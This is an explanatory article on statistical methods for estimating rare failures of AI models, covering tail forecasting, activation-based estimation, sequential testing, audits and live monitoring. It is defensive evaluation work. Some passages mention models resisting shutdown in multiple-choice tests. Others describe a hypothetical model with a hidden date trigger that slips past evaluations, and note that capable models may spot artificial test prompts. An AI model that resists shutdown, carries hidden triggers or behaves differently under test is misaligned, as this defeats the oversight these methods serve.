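We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel distribution. In a Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x with slope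 −1/β.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

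### An invented forecast

Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The fit gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by 0.405.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
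| 1 in 100 (tenth highest measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

If the evaluator had instead taken one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure would have been about 1 in 6,000.

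Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. The first is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In this example, it is about 1 in 60 for 100,000 prompts. The second is behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives about 1 prompt in 2.6 million. The third is aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once.

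If we ignore the 99% of prompts that scored below the top ten, the aggregate risk in this example is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 73% for a million. A failure is likely in the larger deployment, although even the worst prompt would usually produce a harmless answer. About 92% of the expected failures come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

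The slope is also uncertain, because even an efficient estimate from ten scores is typically off by about a third. If the score rose a third more slowly with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 100,000 prompts would fail 1 time in 210 rather than 1 in 60. If it rose a third faster, that prompt would fail 1 time in 23.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each substance. They split these queries into small evaluation sets and larger sets that simulated deployment. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants.

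In most of these tests, the target behaviour was one fixed sentence containing a key fact. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling any responses. This made large tests practical, but the sentence's probability understates the risk because the model could reveal the same fact in many other words.

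For comparison, the paper also fits a normal distribution to all the scores. This log-normal method predicts the tail from the bulk of the prompts, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten highest scores. The table converts the paper's average errors from powers of ten into typical factors.

| Forecast | Evaluation prompts | Deployment prompts | Typical error, Gumbel | Typical error, log-normal |
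|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Full set of queries | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The behaviour-frequency tests used the probability of a single key word, given the words before it, because the full sentences were too unlikely to cross the thresholds.

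The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 47-fold typical error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was still below 2 percentage points.

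The typical error fell from about 105-fold with 100 evaluation prompts to 22-fold with 1,000. The paper reports that accuracy got worse as deployments grew, but in its table the Gumbel error was lower at 90,000 prompts than at 10,000 for three of the four evaluation sizes. The results for the largest deployments are less reliable because 100,000 queries yield only one non-overlapping set of 90,000. With 19 substances and four models, there are at most 76 such forecasts for each evaluation size.

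The direction of the error matters too, since a forecast that is too low can make an unsafe model look acceptable. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate they would expect from an unbiased method. But the Gumbel forecast is the level that 1 in n prompts exceeds, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds it. An evaluator who used this rule and knew the tail exactly would therefore underestimate 63% of the time. The observed 34% suggests that the fitted lines tended to rise too steeply, which makes the forecasts more cautious.

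A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest risk in the evaluation would also be the highest in deployment. When a prompt with an elicitation probability above one half appeared only in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

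These forecasts were easier because the probabilities were much higher, but they still required many responses. An evaluation of 1,000 queries with 100 responses each takes 100,000 responses, 33 times as many as in the running example. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by abandoning queries that are clearly not among the ten most dangerous.

They also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to resist shutdown. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions under each. When no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad choice more likely than not, the method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal method. When they averaged each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

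Angell and colleagues ran a similar test with their importance-sampling estimates. They used the elicitation probabilities of 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the chance that the highest probability among the other 70% would exceed various thresholds. If F(τ) is the share of requests with probabilities at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n requests exceeds it is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were reliable, but this test required far less extrapolation because the 70% was little more than twice the size of the 30%.

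Forecasting has a practical advantage over importance sampling and splitting when failures are severe. Those methods deliberately produce many failures, which can be dangerous if an agent is acting on real systems, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. The paper's method instead trains agents so that the tail of their risk scores is easier to forecast. During training, it repeatedly divides the tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment.

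### Estimating rare outputs from a model's activations

Another way to extrapolate uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to formalize the problem for language models. The task is to estimate the probability of a precisely defined event, for a given model and a precisely defined population of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

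The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish word fragments. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely next token. The researchers picked up to 256 of these target tokens for each model and kind of input, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to roughly 65,000. Ordinary sampling within that limit would almost never produce the target token.

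Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One sampled individual input tokens more often if they raised the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that raised the score.

The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, does not require an input that produces the target token. It splits each input's activations just before the model's output into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. A sorting procedure removes the need to check each one separately.

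For example, suppose the target token appears only when both parts of the input are unusual, and each part is unusual in 1 input out of 10,000, independently of the other. The true probability is 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have an unusual first part and 6.6 an unusual second part, but probably none has both. Recombining every first part with every second part gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion pairs, or 1 in 100 million. If the two parts tended to be unusual together, the true probability would be higher and the estimate would be too low. If just one part determined the outcome, recombination would be no better than ordinary sampling.

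Wu and Hilton also tested a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. They measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, R − log R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. It penalises underestimates more heavily, giving a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better.

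| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk form had the clearest lead in the largest model. Giving the recombination method more inputs improved its estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than those from importance sampling, probably because the two parts of the activations were not really independent. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the study, notes that another sampling method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both forms of importance sampling, but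 the researchers didn't try it because they were more interested in activations.

### How the choice of score changed the ranking

Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator of a real model wouldn't know those probabilities.

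In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaced this step with a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate e, the loss is

∫ from q to e of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5, it penalizes the two about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

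The paper also introduced a new method that applies splitting to activations instead of text. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this method beat all the earlier methods in the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombined activations beat the new method, largely because they tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, which an evaluator should decide before comparing methods.

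The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any text that a user could write. During tuning, fitting a normal distribution instead of a heavy-tailed one typically made the loss about five times as large. The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A probability of 1 in a billion produces about four successes in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

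Both studies covered only tiny models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out, and that the harms that matter usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

### When a good fit gives a wrong forecast

All these forecasts assume that the evaluation prompts and the prompts users later send come from the same population. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both sets from the same 100,000 queries, but an evaluator can't draw from future users' queries.

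The straight-line fit also requires a smooth tail. If no prompt could push a model's elicitation probability above 5%, the line would eventually pass that ceiling and give forecasts that are too high. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, and a bend anywhere in that range would make the forecast wrong.

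The forecasting method is useful only when some prompts come closer to failure than others, and the running example has no smooth tail of this kind. A random sample of 1,000 situations would miss all 20 faulty ones 13.5% of the time. Every elicitation probability would then be zero, leaving no scores to fit. The rest of the time, the sample would include at least one situation that fails half the time, which an ordinary test could find.

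A failure that depends on a rare trigger is harder to notice, because the fit can still look perfect. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Suppose the model in the invented forecast above has such a trigger, that 1 prompt in 50,000 contains it, and that the model then always fails. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the ten highest scores would still lie exactly on the line and the forecast aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts would still be 12%. The true risk would be 88%, and the failure rate per response would be 16 times the forecast.

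Checking the forecast on prompts held back from the fit wouldn't help if they contained no trigger either. The ordinary 95% upper bound would still be correct. After 1,000 prompts with no trigger, it would put the share of prompts containing one at no more than 0.3%, which is far too loose to rule out a share of 1 in 50,000. At that share, the evaluator would need about 150,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one with a trigger.

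Prompts that imitate the trigger may not work, because a capable model might detect inconsistencies, for example in a set of newspaper articles with altered dates. Hilton suggests randomising many details, so that at least a few combinations are convincing, and then estimating the small probability that the trigger fires. This would require a method that detects the trigger inside the model without first finding an input that sets it off.

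Searching for such an input may be hopeless. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input into a string of digits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the string's probability as zero. But that probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, and Wu and Hilton hope to apply the same kind of reasoning to activations.

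So far this has worked best on much simpler systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes 2026 work on wide, untrained networks with random weights, where calculations from the network's structure can beat sampling, including for some rare events. Those calculations rely on random weights and on inputs that follow a simple formula, and a trained language model answering real users has neither.

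## Testing in batches and deciding when to stop

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials beforehand. But evaluators often run a batch, look at the results and then decide whether to run another. This is sensible when trials are expensive, but the usual 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage if the results influence when the test ends.

### How repeated looks inflate the error

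The four earlier fixed-size plans for showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 allow zero, one, two and three failures respectively. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If the evaluator tries the plans in turn, adding trials whenever the model misses the current target, the model gets four chances to pass.

| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance of first passing here | Chance of having passed by now |
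|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 6,294 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| 7,752 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.8% |

A model that first passes at the second look, for example, must fail exactly once in the first 2,995 trials (a 15% chance) and never in the next 1,747 (a 17% chance). The evaluator would report a 95% bound each time, but the real error rate is more than twice the stated 5%.

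Medical researchers met the same problem decades ago. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%. A threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%, provided the researchers fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

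Testing again after adding even one batch can nearly double the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. For tests at the 5% level, *An Ethical Approach to Peeking at Data* puts the maximum at 9.75%. This is the error rate for two independent tests (1 − 0.95²), and the actual rate approaches it when the second batch is much larger than the first. An evaluator who checks after every trial, with no limit on the number of trials, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

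### Wald's sequential test

A better solution is to use a test designed for continuous checking. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced one that compares two specific failure rates. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower. For rates of 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, with k failures in n trials, the ratio is

2^k × (0.998/0.999)^(n − k)

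Each failure doubles the ratio, and each clean trial lowers it by about 0.1%. If a 5% chance of error is allowed in each direction, testing stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, which favours the higher rate, or falls to 1/19, which favours the lower.

The limits follow from comparing how likely the results are under the two rates. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower rate. If the higher rate is true, the total probability of these sequences is about 95%, so if the lower rate is true, it is at most about 5%. The same argument applies in reverse at the lower limit.

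The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, and each clean trial lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.0010015, so accepting the lower rate takes 2.944/0.0010015, or about 2,940 clean trials. Each failure raises the logarithm of the ratio by log 2, or 0.693, and offsetting that takes about 692 more clean trials.

| Failures so far | Trials needed to accept 1 in 1,000 | Accept 2 in 1,000 if they occur within |
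|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,941 | Not possible |
| 3 | 5,020 | Not possible |
| 5 | 6,406 | 525 trials |
| 10 | 9,872 | 3,991 trials |

A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need roughly 15,700 trials. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 8,600 trials for the sequential test if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 6,900 if it is 2 in 1,000. The actual averages are a little higher because the last failure usually pushes the ratio past the upper limit. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two failure rates.

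The test saves the most trials when the model's failure rate is far below the lower of the two rates. At 1 in 10,000, it would take about 3,200 trials on average. The saving is smallest when the failure rate is between the two. Near 1.44 in 1,000, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the average increases to at least 12,500 trials. A single test can take much longer than average, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may run out before reaching a decision. In the running example, the test would still be undecided after 3,000 responses about 94% of the time.

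Accepting the lower rate means only that a model with a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of getting this result, so the true rate could still be above 1 in 1,000. A fixed test could support the same claim with only 1,497 clean trials, but it couldn't validly continue after a failure.

The test also assumes independent draws. In the running example, an evaluator who drew many responses from one faulty situation would see about five failures in the first ten and accept the higher rate, even though the overall rate is 1 in 1,000.

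### Waiting for a fixed number of failures

If the aim is to estimate the failure rate rather than choose between two values, the evaluator can continue until a chosen number of failures, r, has occurred. This is called inverse binomial sampling, and *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) credits it to Haldane in 1945. If the r-th failure occurs on trial n, the estimate described in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) is

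estimated failure rate = (r − 1)/n

The formula subtracts one from r because the test always ends on a failure, which makes r/n too high on average. An evaluator who stopped at the first failure and reported 1/n would overestimate a true rate of 1 in 1,000 about sevenfold on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimate exactly unbiased, but the change makes little difference when failures are rare.

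Because testing stops after a fixed number of failures, r, a lower failure rate makes the test longer rather than the estimate less precise. If failures are half as common, the test takes about twice as long and the random variation in its length also doubles, so the relative error stays about the same. When r is at least 3, the typical relative error is below 1/√(r − 2) whatever the true rate, so waiting for 102 failures keeps it below 10%.

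A guarantee for a single test requires more failures. A theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) implies that 839 failures are enough to put the estimate within 10% of the true rate with 95% probability, and 52 are enough to put it within 50%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching those counts would take about 839,000 and 52,000 trials.

The evaluator in the running example could keep testing until the third failure. This would take 3,000 responses on average, and between about 820 and 6,300 in nine tests out of ten. The relative error would be about 100%, compared with 58% for a fixed 3,000 responses, because a test that ends early by chance gives a very high estimate.

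A model that never fails would keep the test running forever, so the evaluator needs a maximum number of trials. If the test reaches it with fewer than r failures, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson upper bound is still valid. The test ends early only at the r-th failure, so the stopping rule doesn't affect the chance of finding so few. If the r-th failure ends the test, the evaluator calculates the upper bound from the trials before it, which contain r − 1 failures.

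### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and use the latest interval. Each ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at its planned sample size, but the chance that all of them do is much lower.

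Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such intervals using imaginary bets. For each candidate failure rate m, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on every trial, at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. If m is the true rate, the evaluator can't expect to make a profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rules out m if the money reaches 20 units. The interval contains the rates that remain.

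Wald's test can be seen as a bet of this kind. Against a rate of 2 in 1,000, a bet on 1 in 1,000 gains about 0.1% on every clean trial and loses half the money on every failure. A bet that the model never fails reaches 20 times the starting stake after 1,497 clean trials, the same number as in the fixed-size test, but loses everything at the first failure.

The true rate could be anything, so the evaluator can spread the money over many alternatives q. After k failures in n trials, the money held against candidate m is

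average over q of (q/m)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − m))^(n − k)

The table uses a beta distribution for q with a = 1 and b = 1,000, which has a mean of about 1 in 1,000. The evaluator has to choose this distribution before seeing any results. A poor choice makes the intervals wider but doesn't invalidate them. The fixed-sample intervals are two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals. All rates are per 10,000 responses.

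| Result | Fixed-sample 95% interval | Interval valid at every look | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0 to 12.3 | 0 to 14.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 in 3,000 | 2.1 to 29.2 | 1.2 to 35.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 in 30,000 | 6.7 to 14.3 | 5.4 to 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 in 100,000 | 8.1 to 12.2 | 7.1 to 13.6 | 1.6 |

Getting this interval below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials without a failure, compared with 2,995 for a one-sided bound from a fixed-size test. The extra 58% is needed so that the evaluator can continue after a failure. An evaluator who is sure to look only once can use the fixed-size test.

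Some recent methods combine confidence sequences with a deliberate choice of test questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to a benchmark to predict a new model's results, and these predictions help determine which questions to check. The evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough.

An interval of this kind may apply only to the benchmark's own questions. *CELEUS* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error into two parts, one for the uncertainty from checking only some of the questions in a pool and one for the difference between the pool and the population it came from. For rare failures, the second part can be the larger. A pool of 1,000 situations from the running example would contain about two faulty ones on average, and checking the whole pool couldn't reveal the other 18 outside it.

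### Audits in which the tester chooses the cases

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues go further and let an auditor decide what to test next after every result. This kind of audit can't estimate an average failure rate, so the researchers use it to test two competing hypotheses instead.

The model's hypothesis is that the model performs well enough in every subgroup above a minimum size, for example that it answers at least 85% of questions correctly in any group making up at least 5% of the population. The auditor's hypothesis is that their search will settle on a failing subgroup within m observations. Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that a weak subgroup exists. If the auditor's hypothesis is rejected instead, the model has passed this audit but may still have a weak subgroup that the search missed.

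The two are the same question only if m is very large and the auditor's method is certain to eventually find a weak subgroup if one exists. With a weaker auditor, a pass is little evidence of the model's overall safety.

The auditor tests both hypotheses by betting. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will do worse than the threshold. If no weak subgroup exists, these bets can't be profitable on average, however the subgroups are chosen, so the auditor can choose them on any hunch and stop at any time. The cases must still be drawn at random. If the auditor writes them by hand, a failing subgroup may turn out to be smaller than the stated minimum size.

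Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass the model before observation m, because the search might still succeed. From then on, passing an 85% threshold takes at least 19 correct answers in a row, even with the largest possible bet. Their main experiments used m = 40, so the earliest possible pass was at observation 58.

Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated results. They gave the model a weakness in chemistry and set the threshold at 85% accuracy. The model's chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the most severe version to 60–77% in the mildest. They repeated each audit 100 times, with at most 250 observations per audit. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that was told where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15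 to 25 observations. When there was no weakness, no method reported one.

The fixed-plan auditors often passed models that had a real weakness. The passes accurately reflected that the searches had found nothing, but a reader could easily mistake a pass for evidence of safety.

The second experiment audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output agreed with human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories were below the threshold of 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but it came to sample the less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84).

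These weaknesses are far larger than those in the running example. Even in a subgroup of 500 situations (5% of the population) that contained all 20 faulty ones, the model would fail on only 2% of responses, so it would have no weak subgroup by the standards of either experiment. The auditor could lower the minimum size to 0.2% and set the threshold at 99%. A bet that half the responses will fail would then multiply the money by 50 at each failure and roughly halve it at each success. If the auditor had singled out the 20 faulty situations, a failure on the first or second draw would be enough. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in finding the subgroup.

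### Decisions about model updates

Developers also have to decide repeatedly whether a new version is better than the old one. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method for this called SOLD. It scores a prompt 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. SOLD collects human labels one at a time until it can classify the change as an improvement, a deterioration or too small to matter, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision whenever labelling stops.

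An automated judge first predicts the score of every prompt. SOLD uses these predictions to choose which prompts a person should label, and then uses the labels to correct the predictions. Neyman allocation works badly with betting because it rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge were wrong on one of these prompts, the label would have a very large weight. A valid bet must never be able to lose more money than the evaluator has, so the evaluator has to bet very little on every prompt. The evidence then grows slowly even if no such error ever occurs.

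In one example, the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version answers the first prompt correctly. On the second prompt, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, and the first prompt limits the size of the bet about 11 times as much. SOLD avoids this by labelling every prompt at least in proportion to how far its score could fall below the prediction.

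Zhou, Xie and Liu compared the methods in simulations with 3,000 prompts and on MMLU-Pro with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The table gives each method's average number of labels relative to SOLD when the judge's probabilities are not updated during the test.

| Choice of prompts | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform, with the judge's predictions | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Uniform, without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
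| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

In the hardest simulated case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD always needed fewer labels when the judge was more accurate. Most of the saving over plain random labelling came from using the judge's predictions at all, since uniform sampling with the judge needed only 16% to 36% more labels than SOLD.

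The method isn't yet suitable for detecting rare harm. The smallest tolerance in these experiments was 2 percentage points, so an increase in harmful answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would count as too small to matter. A tolerance of 0.05 points would require far more labels.

### Finding a failure, fixing it and retesting

When a test finds a failure, the developer usually changes the model and runs the test again. Because the developer chose the fix in response to the original prompts, those prompts no longer represent the population. If they now produce no failures, that result is not a clean test of the new model.

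In the running example, a set of 3,000 random draws has a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999^3,000) of including any given situation. Suppose the developer fixes each situation that fails and reruns the set until no failures remain, and each fix affects only its own situation. This would repair about five of the 20 faulty situations. The other 15 never appeared in the set, so rerunning it would not reveal them. The observed failure rate falls from about 1 in 1,000 to zero, while the true rate falls only to about 1 in 1,350.

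If 200 situations were faulty instead of 20, the same process would leave about 148 of them and a failure rate of 1 in 135. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to the final clean run would still report an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000.

Retraining a model to fix one failure could also remove similar failures elsewhere or cause new ones. The old prompts can show whether the fix worked where the failure occurred. For example, 299 clean responses to one of these prompts would show that its elicitation probability is now below 1%. Estimating the new model's overall failure rate requires a fresh random sample, drawn from the whole population after the last change.

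The usual sample sizes apply to this new sample, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 again takes 2,995 trials with no failures. The partly repaired model, with its rate of 1 in 1,350, would have an 89% chance of failing at least once in that test. Trials from before the fix don't count, because they tested a different model. If the developer fixes a failure after 1,800 of 3,000 trials and the remaining 1,200 produce no failures, the upper bound is about 1 in 400. A confidence sequence also has to start again, with one unit of money.

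*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to control software from outside suppliers. Every test episode starts from a newly drawn state, and the software is accepted only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is below a set limit.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass, even if each attempt uses fresh samples. Suppose every fix fails and the failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Each new test of 2,995 trials still has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so after ten attempts the model has a 40% chance of having passed at least once. The developer can correct for this by allowing a smaller chance of a false pass at each attempt. If attempt j is allowed a chance of 5%/(j(j + 1)), the total is no more than 5%, however many attempts there are. The first three attempts then require 3,688, 4,786 and 5,478 trials without a failure.

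Such a correction requires counting every attempt. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* points out that this is hard when many researchers use the same public data, because each would have to know how many tests the others had run. A developer can count its own attempts and draw new prompts for each one, but everyone who uses a public benchmark gets the same prompts.

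## Sampling live use over time or testing on set dates

Earlier sections treated the failure rate as fixed until the developer changes the model. Once a model is in use, the rate can also change because people start using it differently or engineers change the software around it, so the evaluator has to choose when to test as well as which situations to test.

### A fault that appears on day 10

Suppose an evaluator can examine 3,000 conversations a month, and on day 10 a fault starts to make 1% of all conversations fail. Examining 100 random live conversations every day gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding the fault on day 10 and a 95% chance of finding it by the end of day 12. Testing 3,000 conversations on the first of each month is almost certain to find the fault, but not until day 31.

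If the service handles a million conversations a day, the fault causes about 210,000 failures before the monthly test. With daily samples, the fault lasts 1.6 days on average and causes about 16,000 failures.

Daily sampling loses this advantage when the fault is rarer.

| Fault rate | Daily samples find it on the first day | Daily samples find it before day 31 | Daily sampling needed for a 95% chance | Next monthly test finds it |
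|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 3 days | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 88% | 30 days | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 19% | 300 days | 26% |

At 1 in 10,000, both schedules need about ten months for a 95% chance, because the total number of trials is what limits them.

A single failure is a useful alarm only if failures were very rare before. If 1 in 1,000 conversations was already failing, a daily sample of 100 would include a failure about one day in ten. The evaluator could wait for two failures in one day, which would happen about once in 215 days without a new fault. With the new fault, it would happen on 30% of days, so the average delay in detecting the fault would rise to 3.3 days. A sequential test that adds up evidence over several days would usually do better.

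### Two episodes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a real fault of about this size. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after user complaints became more frequent, and deployed a fix on 4 September.

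A random sample of 100 requests a day would have had a 55% chance of including a misrouted request on the first day, and 96% within four days. But a reviewer would have had to notice that the response was worse. If only one in ten misrouted responses was visibly worse, it would have taken about 37 days at the initial misrouting rate to have a 95% chance of sampling one. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

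The result would also have depended on where the evaluator sampled. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A test of 3,000 requests on Google's service would have had at most about a 1% chance of including a misrouted request. Anthropic published these percentages but not the request counts behind them. It said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

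A second episode followed in spring 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the product software each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API, which other software uses to query the model, was unaffected. A monthly test through the API would therefore have found none of the three problems, however many trials it used.

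### When a dated test is better

Before release there is no live use to sample, so a test on a set date is the only option. It is also the better option when the harm is too serious to allow even once. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the service handles a million a day. The failure happens about every ten days, but sampling 100 conversations a day would take about 800 years to have a 95% chance of catching one. A test before release can concentrate on the requests most likely to cause the failure.

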